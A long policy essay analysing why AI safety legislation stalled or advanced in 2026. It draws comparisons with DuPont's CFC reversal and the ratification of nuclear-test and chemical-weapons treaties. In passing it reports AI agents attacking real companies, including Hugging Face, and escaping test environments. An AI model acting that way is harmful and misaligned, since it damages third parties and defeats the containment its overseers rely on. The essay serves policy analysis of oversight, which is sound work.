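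Removing the moratorium was also an easy vote for senators who didn't want new rules, because it left the status quo in place. The 99 senators who voted for it had not agreed to any AI safety law. Congress had also not passed a comprehensive one after the Senate's AI Insight Forums in 2023. In December 2025 President Trump again tried to block state AI laws, this time by ordering the Justice Department to challenge them in court.

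### Why the bills stalled in September 2026

Over the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked real companies, and leading executives were asking for a slower pace. If a lack of evidence had been the main obstacle in Congress, a safety bill should have had good prospects that September. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week.

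Four days later, Gold and Wu (2026) found in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that members still did not agree. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, spoke of a "partnership" with AI companies. OpenAI supported talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, but Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups worried that the result would let the industry police itself. More evidence that AI agents can escape would not have resolved this dispute, because everyone in the talks could accept that evidence and still disagree about who should enforce the rules.

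Senator John Kennedy proposed a narrower bill requiring a kill switch that companies would control. He said a wider AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterm elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). He planned to ask for unanimous consent, a quick procedure that makes every senator a veto player because a single objection can stop it. In December some lawmakers were still asking for a kill switch.

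Timing also mattered, because Congress had little time left before the elections and some members had reason to wait for the result. A party that expects to win more seats can get a stricter bill by waiting, while one that expects to lose may prefer to pass a weak bill now. These choices depend little on how dangerous members think AI is.

### The midterms and the votes now needed

The November elections changed the veto players more than any briefing had. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). From January, Democrats will choose which bills get hearings and votes. Hakeem Jeffries is due to replace Johnson as House speaker and take over setting the House's agenda.

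By early December, three serious bills were in circulation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing a model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and has no binding federal safety standards. Both bills rely on independent organisations to evaluate the models.

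The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, goes further. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally. A federal agency could limit how fast a developer's AI capabilities grow and require a certain level of human oversight, which in effect would let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Most of these measures would start only after 18 months.

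The original version of FRONTIER had a Republican co-leader, Jay Obernolte. Trahan then made the bill stricter by narrowing its preemption of state laws, expanding incident reporting and adding audits for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte has not signed on to the new version, though he and Trahan are still talking.

Ignorance of the subject is an unlikely reason, because Obernolte has a master's degree in artificial intelligence. Beyer, who took up graduate study in machine learning while in Congress, supports the strictest of the three bills. Two members are too few to generalize from, but they are among the best informed in the House on this subject, and they hold different positions.

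The table shows how many Republican votes these bills would need if every Democrat supported them and every member voted. The Senate figure counts independents who caucus with the Democrats as Democrats.

| Decision | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | at least 259 | none |
| End debate on a bill in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
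| Override a veto in the House | 290 | at least 259 | up to 31 |
| Approve a treaty in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has resisted anything that could slow the industry. If he vetoes a bill, its supporters need 11 of the 44 Republican senators to override him, instead of just four to pass it. Congress can in principle pass a law over his opposition, but a treaty needs both the same 11 votes and his support, because the Senate can't approve a treaty he has not submitted.

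The president's limit may not be fixed, however. Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR would in effect formalise how his administration already handles new models. If he accepts informal approval before release, he might sign a law that requires something similar, and 60 votes in the Senate would then be enough. A briefing that persuaded him to sign would help the bill more than winning over seven more Republican senators.

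### How briefings compare with the other causes

The election raised the Democrats' Senate seats from 47 to 56, a gain of nine. As a rough comparison, if briefings had instead raised every Republican senator's chance of voting for a safety bill by 5 percentage points, about the effect Zelizer's briefings had on cosponsorship, they would have added between two and three votes in the old Senate, which had 53 Republicans. In the new Senate, with 44 Republicans, they would add about two. That is half the extra votes supporters need to end debate, but less than a fifth of those they need to override a veto.

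The calculation probably overstates the effect of briefings, because cosponsoring a bill is easier than voting against one's party. It probably overstates the effect of the election too, because it assumes that all the new Democrats will support strict rules. But it does suggest that elections produce large shifts in votes and that information helps to win the last few.

The effect of evidence is harder to judge for AI incidents, because an incident informs legislators and also changes the politics. It is itself technical information, and legislators can check much of it without trusting a campaigner. It also reaches voters at the same time, which makes it less politically risky for legislators to act. A private briefing usually only informs the legislator. Newsom's order and much of the new legislation closely followed the incidents, which may have been necessary for the stronger bills.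 They clearly weren't enough to produce a law, since Congress had the same news in September and still could not agree.

Public opinion pushed in the same direction. An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But the question did not separate AI from data centres, which candidates of both parties had campaigned against. Anger about a building site or an electricity bill gives a senator no particular reason to support tests for dangerous capabilities.

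Another cause had little to do with how AI works. In November the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia admitted an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. The scandal led members of both parties to push for tighter controls on chip exports, and AP reports that it added to the urgency about AI in general. If a safety bill passes in 2027, briefings, incidents, voters and this scandal will all be possible causes, and a writer could easily credit whichever one they favour.

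Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied AI lawmaking in US states before most of these pressures existed. They surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and examined how Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed AI laws between 2019 and 2022. They found that legislators from both parties were often willing to compromise, partly because legislators deferred to nonpartisan experts such as academics. Cooperation became harder as lobbying grew more organised and proposals moved from studying AI to regulating it. Only about 2 per cent of the legislators contacted answered the survey. The case studies covered only bills that passed, and experts may have testified just as well for bills that failed.

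Still, what happened later fits the pattern that politicians listened to experts more readily when few of them had taken a position. By 2026, many had taken sides on preemption and on who should test models. Fewer have a fixed position on recursive self-improvement, which is a newer subject. Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act limits it most strictly and is the only one with a Republican sponsor.

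## Whether technical evidence moves the AI industry

AI developers have no vote in California's legislature, but the state's second AI safety bill became law without most of the provisions they had fought in the first. If evidence persuaded companies to accept strict rules, legislators would have one less reason to reject those rules. But AI companies already know more about their systems than any legislator does, so lack of information is unlikely to be their main reason for opposing rules. Evidence would win their support only if it changed how they expect a rule to affect them or what they expect governments to do without their consent.

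### How firms block rules without a vote

Lobbying gives AI companies regular contact with people who can block an agreement. British ministers recorded at least 530 AI-related meetings with the AI industry and its supporters from October 2024 to December 2025, according to a count by lgonza and a co-author. The science and technology department held 314 of them, or about five a week. Industry voices there outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings with the department, compared with 28 for all non-industry voices combined. ControlAI had about one ministerial meeting across all departments.

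The count understates the amount of lobbying because it leaves out special advisers, informal contacts and MPs' own meetings, which nobody has to disclose. It also doesn't show what ministers heard or whether it changed a decision. Meeting companies is part of a minister's job, and some of these conversations may have had little to do with safety rules. The comparison with ControlAI exaggerates the imbalance, because ControlAI mostly approached backbenchers.

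Campaign money can influence legislators even if nobody spends it. Suppose a company sets aside $1 million to oppose each of ten legislators if they back a strict AI bill. If all ten drop the bill, the company spends nothing, so recorded spending is a poor measure of the threat's effect. Campaigners for strict rules spend money too. AP reports that a group called Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign in early December 2026 to halt frontier AI development.

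A company can also threaten to move its investment elsewhere. Suppose a rule would cost it $30 million a year and moving would cost $200 million. Moving makes financial sense only if the company expects the rule to last more than about seven years and would no longer be subject to it after moving. If the law covers every system sold in the market, the company would also have to stop selling there to escape it. Legislators rarely know these costs, so they can't easily tell whether the company is bluffing.

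Companies' control of expertise may be their hardest advantage to counter, because legislators need to know whether a rule is affordable and the companies have most of that information. The best precedent is the dispute over chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The largest producer, the American company DuPont, resisted limits for over a decade and then reversed its position within three weeks.

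### DuPont's long resistance

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. Because chlorine acts as a catalyst, a single atom could destroy many ozone molecules.

According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), DuPont responded by joining other producers in funding a research programme costing $3 million to $5 million and telling Congress that it was safe to wait two or three years for the results. It warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people. It also promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. But nobody had agreed what evidence would be enough, as with the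 milestones in the later dispute over AI policy.

American consumers turned against CFC spray cans before the research was settled. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, said it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans, and other companies followed. The United States banned most uses of CFCs in sprays in 1978. European producers kept selling CFCs for sprays, and Maxwell and Briscoe report that American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market. DuPont therefore had good reason to insist that any further limits also apply to its foreign competitors.

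In 1979 DuPont reported that several chemicals could in principle replace CFCs, but that they would cost at least twice as much and need ten years of research. Edward Parson, a historian of the ozone negotiations, explains in Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011) that most people took this to mean that replacing CFCs would be very hard. The threat of wider American regulation then faded, and within a year DuPont and the other producers had stopped looking for substitutes. New scientific reports had also lowered the expected ozone loss from 10–15 per cent to 2–4 per cent.

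At a government workshop in 1986, DuPont repeated its 1979 assessment, having done no more research. This time, environmental advocates and officials persuaded most people that substitutes were possible with several years' work and a higher price. The facts had not changed, but DuPont no longer controlled how people interpreted them. Legislators who depend on a company for information can still ask others to interpret it.

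### From a limit to a complete phase-out

British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but did not yet know whether CFCs had caused it. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, combined existing atmospheric models with new figures showing that CFC production was growing again. They found that this growth would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tried. Steed and the head of the industry's lobbying group also believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first.

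That September, DuPont called for an international limit on CFC emissions. It still saw no immediate danger at current levels, but said scientists couldn't specify a safe rate of growth. It estimated that substitutes could be available in quantity within about five years if companies had an incentive to make them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1986 | DuPont scientists find that growing CFC production would deplete ozone |
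| September 1986 | DuPont supports an international limit |
| September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol, which would cut CFCs by half over about a decade |
| 22 February 1988 | Three senators ask DuPont to honour its promise to stop |
| 4 March 1988 | DuPont refuses |
| 14 March 1988 | The Senate approves the Montreal Protocol |
| 15 March 1988 | The Ozone Trends Panel releases its main findings |
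| 24 March 1988 | DuPont announces that it will stop making CFCs |
| September 1988 | The head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first calls for cuts beyond the Protocol |
| June 1990 | Governments agree to end CFC production by 2000 |

DuPont had not asked for cuts as deep as those in the Montreal Protocol. The American delegation proposed a 95 per cent reduction in December 1986 and settled for 50 per cent the following spring, according to a chronology from the New Jersey Institute of Technology. Parson says that DuPont and other American producers protested loudly throughout the talks that they had never agreed to more than a freeze. Smith (1998), a study of the ethics of DuPont's strategy, says that DuPont lobbied for a stronger agreement in this period. DuPont's letter of 4 March 1988 supports Parson's account, because in it the company told the senators that the evidence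 did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions".

The Senate approved the Protocol by 83 votes to none after two minutes of debate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Ratifies Pact on Ozone*. The Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists organised by NASA, released its findings the next day, so their publication can't explain the senators' votes.

The panel reanalysed nearly all the existing measurements and found that ozone over much of the Northern Hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3.0 per cent between 1969 and 1986, and by 2.3 to 6.2 per cent in winter. Models had predicted winter losses of only 0.8 to 2.0 per cent. The panel also concluded that human-made chlorine was the main cause of the Antarctic hole. But it rejected earlier satellite reports of a global loss of about 1 per cent a year, because they relied on wrong assumptions about an ageing instrument. Rejecting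 these exaggerated reports made the panel harder to dismiss as alarmist.

Nine days later, DuPont said it would phase out CFCs completely. It told senators that the panel's report was "important new information", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. The company set no end date, but officials hoped to have substitutes for refrigeration within five years.

### What the dates say about DuPont's motives

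The technical evidence is a strong candidate to explain the timing of DuPont's 1988 decision. On 4 March DuPont refused to stop making CFCs, and on 24 March it agreed to stop. The panel's report was the main new development in between. The Senate also approved the treaty, but DuPont had known about that treaty for six months. The EPA didn't call for deeper cuts until September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

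However, the panel's report also made stricter law more likely. Congress was already considering bills that went beyond the Protocol, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. Maxwell and Briscoe write that DuPont officials expected the findings to speed up regulation, and that one executive warned colleagues that competitors might announce their withdrawal first and take the credit. We therefore can't tell from the timing of DuPont's decision how far it was responding to the science itself or to what lawmakers and competitors would do about it.

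McFarland's role makes publication look especially important. He was the only industry member of the panel, so he probably knew much of what it had found before DuPont's refusal of 4 March. Yet he and Steed did not recommend cutting production until the report came out. He may have had to keep the results confidential, but DuPont may also have responded mainly because everyone else could now see them.

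Fear of regulation explains DuPont's 1986 decision to support an international limit on CFCs better than the scientific evidence does. Scientists had not yet explained the Antarctic ozone hole, and DuPont's own scientists had found a reason to limit growth in CFC production but not to end it. An international limit could help DuPont avoid stricter American rules that would not apply to European producers.

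A third explanation is that DuPont wanted to sell substitutes. CFCs were barely profitable, and the company expected the new chemicals to sell for five to ten times as much. Suppose a $500 refrigerator contains $2 worth of CFCs. A substitute at seven times the price adds $12, or 2.4 per cent. A manufacturer has no reason to pay this while its rivals use CFCs, but a rule that makes every manufacturer switch barely affects sales. Regulation could therefore create a market for DuPont's new products without much harm to its customers.

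Some people go further and claim that DuPont already had a secret breakthrough. Dialogue Earth notes that DuPont patented a process for making one leading substitute in 1980 and applied for more than 20 related patents around the time of the Protocol. But Parson says the crucial advances came from early 1988 onwards. He traces the story of a secret breakthrough to a 1993 article based on interviews with executives at a British competitor.

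Patent records support Parson's account. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, counted American patents that mentioned any of 14 possible substitutes. The number was low and flat before 1987, then rose well above the level predicted from similar chemicals. Her main estimate is a 400 per cent increase, although another method gives 135 per cent. Patents rose gradually after governments signed the Protocol, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. A company with a hidden breakthrough would be expected to file a burst of patents soon after the signing.

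Maxwell and Briscoe still argue that DuPont's economic interests shaped its choices. Their argument doesn't depend on a secret breakthrough, because the company could expect to benefit from its skill in developing substitutes even if they were unfinished. Smith reports that research spending on substitutes stayed below half the company's usual rate, relative to sales, until 1988. DuPont therefore seems to have been keeping its options open rather than rushing towards a new market. Most likely, fear of regulation led DuPont to accept limits in 1986, and the panel's report pushed it to a full phase-out in 1988. The prospect of profit made both decisions easier.

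DuPont kept opposing some rules after it accepted the science. In January 1990 it told Congress that ending CFC production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy site. The following year, when its substitutes were further along, its executives encouraged the EPA to speed up the phaseout. President George H. W. Bush then set a deadline of the end of 1995, earlier than the one DuPont had opposed.

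These events suggest that some evidence about a rule's cost appears only after the rule exists. DuPont had little reason to find out how cheaply it could replace CFCs until it expected to lose them. Dugoua argues that the modest first agreement made companies innovate, which lowered the expected cost of stricter limits later. A moderate AI rule might similarly lead companies to develop better ways to test and control their systems. A study done before the rule passed could then greatly overestimate the cost of compliance.

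DuPont also had much less to lose from a ban on CFCs than an AI company would from a ban on its main product. Smith reports that CFCs made up only about 2 per cent of DuPont's sales. A ban on frontier AI would remove most of the revenue of a company whose business is selling it, and no substitute has yet emerged that could earn as much. The ozone case is a better precedent for rules that let such companies keep selling AI in a safer form than for a ban.

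### AI companies hold most of the evidence

Scientists could measure the ozone layer without DuPont's permission, but an AI company runs many tests on its newest systems before outsiders have access to them, and it decides how much to publish. Even the company's own staff may not fully understand the results. Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits of frontier developers, told AP that it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do.

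An outside panel could therefore bring DuPont information that the company did not fully control, whereas AI companies are often the first to learn of a danger. More evidence can still change their behaviour if it becomes public, or if it reveals a failure they hadn't expected. The attack on Hugging Face revealed such a failure, and it became public because it harmed another company.

### What companies said after the incidents

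Several appeals for restraint followed the summer's incidents. AI company employees circulated a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries.

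Other companies were less willing to change course. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and said that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. A general slowdown would threaten Nvidia's chip sales, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has portrayed the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as an opponent of meaningful federal regulation of his business.

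Yet Zuckerberg and Huang both signed an accord with President Trump in September, alongside Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Sundar Pichai of Google. AP reports that the accord is voluntary and relies largely on measures such as internal and external safety auditors. It leaves room for later regulation, but Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

Signing a voluntary accord reveals little about what a company would accept in law. Suppose a legislator thinks three of the six companies would support binding rules and three would oppose them. If all six sign, the legislator still doesn't know which are which. A company would reveal more by supporting a particular bill that would delay its own products or let a regulator block them.

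### Learning, fear of the law, or advantage

If the companies learned from evidence, their leaders should have changed their views on the danger or on their companies' safeguards. But the leaders were warning the public long before the incidents. Musk said in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction", and Amodei said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of things going very badly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei had already complained that political institutions were moving too slowly for AI.

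The incidents could still have changed how much executives trusted current safeguards. An executive can believe for years that advanced AI may cause a catastrophe and still trust the safeguards around today's systems. Learning that agents can escape a test environment would weaken that trust without changing the executive's estimate of the long-term danger. This would explain why someone who had long warned about AI began asking for a slower pace only after the summer.

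Fear of harsher law could have produced the same statements. Suppose a company's ideal is 1 on the earlier scale of strictness, which is also the status quo. It thinks Congress is equally likely to pass a rule at 7 or to change nothing. Its expected distance from its ideal is 3, so it would accept any certain rule up to 4. If an incident raises the chance of the strict rule to 80 per cent, the company would accept anything up to 5.8, even if its view of the danger hasn't changed.

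OpenAI's call for national rules fits this explanation fairly well. A company facing many state laws may prefer a single federal one, just as DuPont preferred an international agreement to stricter rules at home. But a company that sincerely wanted effective regulation could also prefer one national standard, so the preference alone doesn't reveal OpenAI's motive.

Finally, a leading company might want rules that protect its position. Quartz read an earlier essay by Amodei partly as "a positioning statement". A slower pace could help a company that is already ahead, especially if smaller rivals struggled to pay for compliance. However, Lawfare reports that Amodei has repeatedly asked for lighter burdens on smaller companies that are not at the frontier. This counts against the charge that he wants rules to hold back smaller rivals, but lighter burdens for them would not help a frontier developer's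 most serious rivals, which are other frontier developers.

The ozone case is a reason to be cautious about such charges. DuPont's European competitors suspected that it supported limits because of a technical breakthrough, but the patent record offers little support for this. DuPont also wanted assurances that the treaty would not help those competitors, but any company will want rules to bind its rivals equally, whether it is worried about safety or about losing business.

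The three explanations predict different behaviour once the pressure eases. A company that fears regulation should lose interest when the threat recedes, as CFC producers did when they dropped their research on substitutes around 1980. A company seeking an advantage should oppose rules that slow it more than its competitors. A company that has learned from the incidents should keep supporting strict testing even if Congress loses interest. The bills awaiting the new Congress will test these explanations, because companies will have to respond to specific duties. AP reports that it is so far unclear how much oversight they would accept.

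### Whether AI workers have a veto

Executives also need the cooperation of the people who build their systems. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, argued that AI workers can act as veto players. In his example, employees, company managers and the American government all had to agree before widespread work on autonomous weapons could begin, and many employees refused.

In April 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, an AI contract with the Pentagon, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract. The employees had power because they were hard to replace. Belfield also cites a small British survey in which 16 per cent of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers.

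Employees at AI companies have an informal veto, which works only if enough of them act together. They can delay a more dangerous system by refusing to work on it, but they can't force Congress to pass a law. A letter such as "Pacing the Frontier" can still put pressure on managers to support such a law, because managers who ignore it risk losing staff.

Belfield thought AI workers' future power depended on how united they remained and whether the supply of skilled people caught up with demand. AI may now weaken that power. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that in four years, AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If companies come to need fewer engineers, engineers' threats to quit will have less effect.

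Workers would still know about tests and failures that legislators never see, and that knowledge could become more valuable than their labour. But Belfield points out that technology companies often use non-disclosure agreements, which can keep employees from speaking publicly even after they leave.

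## What past treaties show about evidence and ratification

Governments have signed hundreds of trade agreements and several major arms control treaties, so there is a much longer record outside AI of how informed domestic players affect international agreements. Trade agreements are common enough that researchers can measure how much domestic veto players reduce the chance of a deal. Arms control is more like AI, because senators had to judge technologies they couldn't examine and rivals they didn't trust.

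### How much veto players lower the chance of a deal

Mansfield, Milner and Pevehouse (2007), in *Vetoing Co-operation*, studied agreements in which countries give each other better access to their markets. They examined 194 countries from 1950 to 1999, counting each pair of countries in each year as a separate case. A pair signed an agreement in about 0.7 per cent of the almost 340,000 cases.

The study measured veto players with Witold Henisz's index, which runs from 0 to 1. A country scores higher when more branches of government can check the executive and when parties other than the executive's control those branches. The average score was about 0.18 and the highest was about 0.7. Raising one country's score from the average to the highest cut the predicted chance of an agreement by more than half, and raising both countries' scores cut it by more than three quarters.

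Each extra branch adds less to the index than the one before, so the study has no single figure for the effect of one more veto player. Its coefficients imply that a rise of 0.1 in one country's score lowers the chance of an agreement by about 15 per cent. But when Mansfield and colleagues allowed for fixed differences between countries, the coefficients fell by more than half, which implies that the same rise lowers the chance by only 6 or 7 per cent. Part of the larger estimate probably reflects other differences between countries with many veto players and the rest.

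A simulation in the same study does let us calculate the effect of each added player. It created 500 imaginary countries, each with one to six veto players, and placed the players' ideal points and the status quo at random on a line. Two countries could agree only if all their players wanted to move policy in the same direction, so the status quo had to lie to one side of all their ideal points. With *n* players in total across the two countries, the chance of this is 2/(*n* + 1). It is 67 per cent with two players, 50 per cent with three, 40 per cent with four and 29 per cent with six.

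Real veto players don't have random preferences. If evidence of a danger convinced all of them that the existing rules were too weak, they could all accept some stricter rule, however many of them there were. But a single player who wasn't convinced could still block any change.

The effect of veto players also depends on what an agreement contains. They had a larger effect on customs unions and other deep forms of integration, and less than half the usual effect on arrangements in which only one side opened its market. Mansfield and colleagues suggest that deeper agreements hurt some groups more, and that those groups are then more likely to have a veto player on their side. By the same reasoning, a promise to share reports of AI incidents should meet less resistance than a limit on the size of the AI systems companies may train.

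Veto players can also change an agreement's contents before letting it through. In *Veto Players and the Contents of Preferential Trade Agreements*, Elsig and Allee (2017) found that veto players systematically shape what these agreements include and leave out. Counting signed treaties therefore misses part of their influence, which is easier to see in individual cases.

### The limited test ban of 1963

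The Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, but allowed them underground. American, British and Soviet negotiators initialled it in Moscow in July 1963. The US Senate approved it that September by 80 votes to 19, which was 14 more votes than the treaty needed.

Technical evidence affected the treaty before any senator voted on it. Monitors could easily confuse a small underground explosion with an earthquake, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, opposed a complete ban without adequate on-site inspections. The Office of the Historian's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara* (1963) records their view that a ban leaving underground tests legal did not require such inspections. Negotiators avoided the hardest verification problem by leaving underground tests out of the ban.

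In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the chiefs set four conditions for supporting a limited ban:

- The Soviet Union must not have, or be able to gain, an important lead that the United States couldn't overcome under the treaty.
- Successful cheating must not seriously affect the military balance.
- The United States must be able to leave without difficulty.
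- If the treaty did not fully meet the first two conditions, it had to bring enough benefits elsewhere to compensate.

The chiefs' technical findings were mostly unfavourable to the treaty. The Soviet Union was probably ahead in very large bombs, where the treaty would stop the United States from catching up, and it could probably catch up in small weapons by testing underground. The chiefs also expected it to cheat wherever that was reasonably safe. But they thought that larger secret tests in the air or under water would probably be detected, and that whatever the Soviets learned by cheating would hardly change the overall balance.

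The US Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty because it might divide the Soviet Union from China and slow the spread of nuclear weapons. In return they asked for four safeguards: an ambitious underground testing programme, well-equipped weapons laboratories, readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere, and better detection of foreign tests.

Senators heard conflicting answers to the same questions. Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, told them that the Soviets might have gained a "decisive lead" and that the United States needed more tests to build a missile defence. Harold Brown, the Pentagon's head of research, replied that the main problems of missile defence, such as telling warheads from decoys, had little to do with nuclear testing. According to *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963), a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists,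 which supported the treaty, many senators were confused by the scientists' contradictory claims. The directors of the two main weapons laboratories also disagreed, with Norris Bradbury of Los Alamos supporting the treaty and John Foster of Livermore opposing it.

Legislators who studied the evidence carefully sometimes still opposed ratification. In the Congressional Record's *The Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a senator describes reading all the testimony available to him and talking at length with both Teller and Averell Harriman, who had negotiated the treaty. He then announces that he will vote against it.

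Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader in the Senate, was among the senators whose support mattered most, because other Republicans and some conservative Democrats followed him. He was sceptical at first. *The Ratification of the Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2025), on the history blog Fascinating Politics, credits the Joint Chiefs with persuading him. On 9 September he said he would vote for the treaty, the same day a Senate subcommittee warned of "serious and perhaps formidable military disadvantages", according to *Test-Ban Treaty* (1963), a report in the New Zealand newspaper the Press.

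Dirksen and the Democratic leader, Mike Mansfield, had also asked President Kennedy for a public letter. In his *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views*, Kennedy (1963) gave eight assurances. He promised to continue underground testing and to keep the weapons laboratories strong, and he addressed side issues such as Soviet troops in Cuba. Kennedy wrote that his officials had already covered these matters in committee, so the letter contained little new information. It was valuable because the president had now made the promises publicly and in his own name, which would make them harder to abandon.

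The letter and the chiefs' support may not have decided the result, since Time reported that only the size of the majority was ever in serious doubt. Promises like these can win over military veto players but undo part of what an agreement was meant to achieve. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, argues that the treaty helped both superpowers develop nuclear weapons by making underground tests routine.

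### Chemical weapons and trial inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 banned the production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Many ordinary products are made with chemicals that can also be used in weapons, so inspectors needed access to commercial plants. U.S. senators therefore had to judge whether the inspections would detect violations and whether they would expose companies' trade secrets.

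Chemical companies had helped answer the second question. According to FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC*, they helped draft the reporting and inspection procedures and the protections for confidential information, and tested the procedures independently. The president of their trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, testified to the Senate nine days before the vote. Companies that would have to admit inspectors had good reason to look for flaws in the treaty, which made their support more credible than an arms control group's. They also stood to gain from ratification, because the treaty would restrict trade in some chemicals with countries that stayed out.

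Opponents drew different lessons from other trials. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) cited trial inspections run by the American government as evidence that companies would lose confidential information. It also warned that as many as 8,000 companies might face new reporting duties. Supporters put the number most likely to face routine inspections and detailed reporting at about 140. Both figures could be right, because many companies would only have to file forms.

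The Senate had planned to vote in September 1996, but the White House withdrew the treaty on the day of the vote. Foreign Policy In Focus says that Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, had led the opposition, and that the Republican presidential candidate, Bob Dole, and two former defence secretaries had lobbied against the treaty at the last minute. The Senate approved it on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed (Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 51* (1997)).

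The industry trials can't explain why the treaty succeeded in April after failing in September, because companies had taken part in the negotiations years earlier. The politics and the terms changed between the two dates. The presidential election was over, and supporters and opponents had negotiated 28 conditions under the Republican leader, Trent Lott. A few days before the vote, President Clinton also agreed to reorganise the government's foreign policy agencies, which Helms had long demanded.

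Lott, the pivotal Republican, was still wavering near the end. Clinton promised him in a letter to be ready to withdraw from the treaty if it harmed American security or encouraged the spread of chemical weapons (The Independent). Lott then voted yes, although he accepted much of the opponents' technical case, agreeing that the treaty would do little to stop countries such as Iraq and North Korea (The Spokesman-Review). He said the country would be "marginally better off" with the treaty, and that the country's credibility was at stake because presidents of both parties had committed to it (Disarmament Diplomacy).

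One new senator gave a clearer account of learning about the convention, recalling in the Congressional Record that they started with "very limited knowledge" and studied it thoroughly before deciding. Even with that better understanding, the senator would have voted against the original version, and changed position because negotiation had improved the terms.

### The complete test ban that failed

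The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty would have extended the 1963 ban to underground explosions. The Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48 on 13 October 1999, with one senator voting "present". Supporters were 18 votes short of two thirds.

Two technical questions dominated the debate. Opponents doubted that the United States could keep ageing weapons reliable without testing them, or that monitors could detect very small secret explosions. To keep the weapons reliable without testing, the government relied on computer simulations and experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion. Days before the vote, the directors of the three weapons laboratories told senators that the existing weapons were safe and reliable. They thought the simulations and experiments had a good chance of keeping them that way, but couldn't guarantee it.

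The laboratory directors could hardly have given an honest guarantee of how a weapon would perform decades later, but their answer gave senators no clear endorsement to follow. In 1963, by contrast, the Joint Chiefs had stated what they needed and concluded that the risks were acceptable. A legislator who asks an AI developer's safety staff to guarantee that a future system will stay under control would probably get an answer much like the laboratory directors'.

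Their testimony probably didn't defeat the treaty, though. Senator Jon Kyl and his allies had been briefing Republican colleagues in private for months. By the time the Senate scheduled a debate, they had enough votes to block the treaty, and the hearings came afterwards. A well-organised information campaign seems to have helped the opponents here, although many of the senators they briefed may have disliked the treaty already.

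The chairman of the Joint Chiefs and 32 winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics also backed the treaty, and Clinton had promised safeguards much like those of 1963. But six former defence secretaries opposed it. Legislators can choose whom to believe when respected people disagree, and Republican senators had more reason to trust the former secretaries than physicists or a Democratic president.

Shortly before the vote, 62 senators signed a letter asking to delay it. The Senate had set the timetable by unanimous consent, so a few opponents could block a change.

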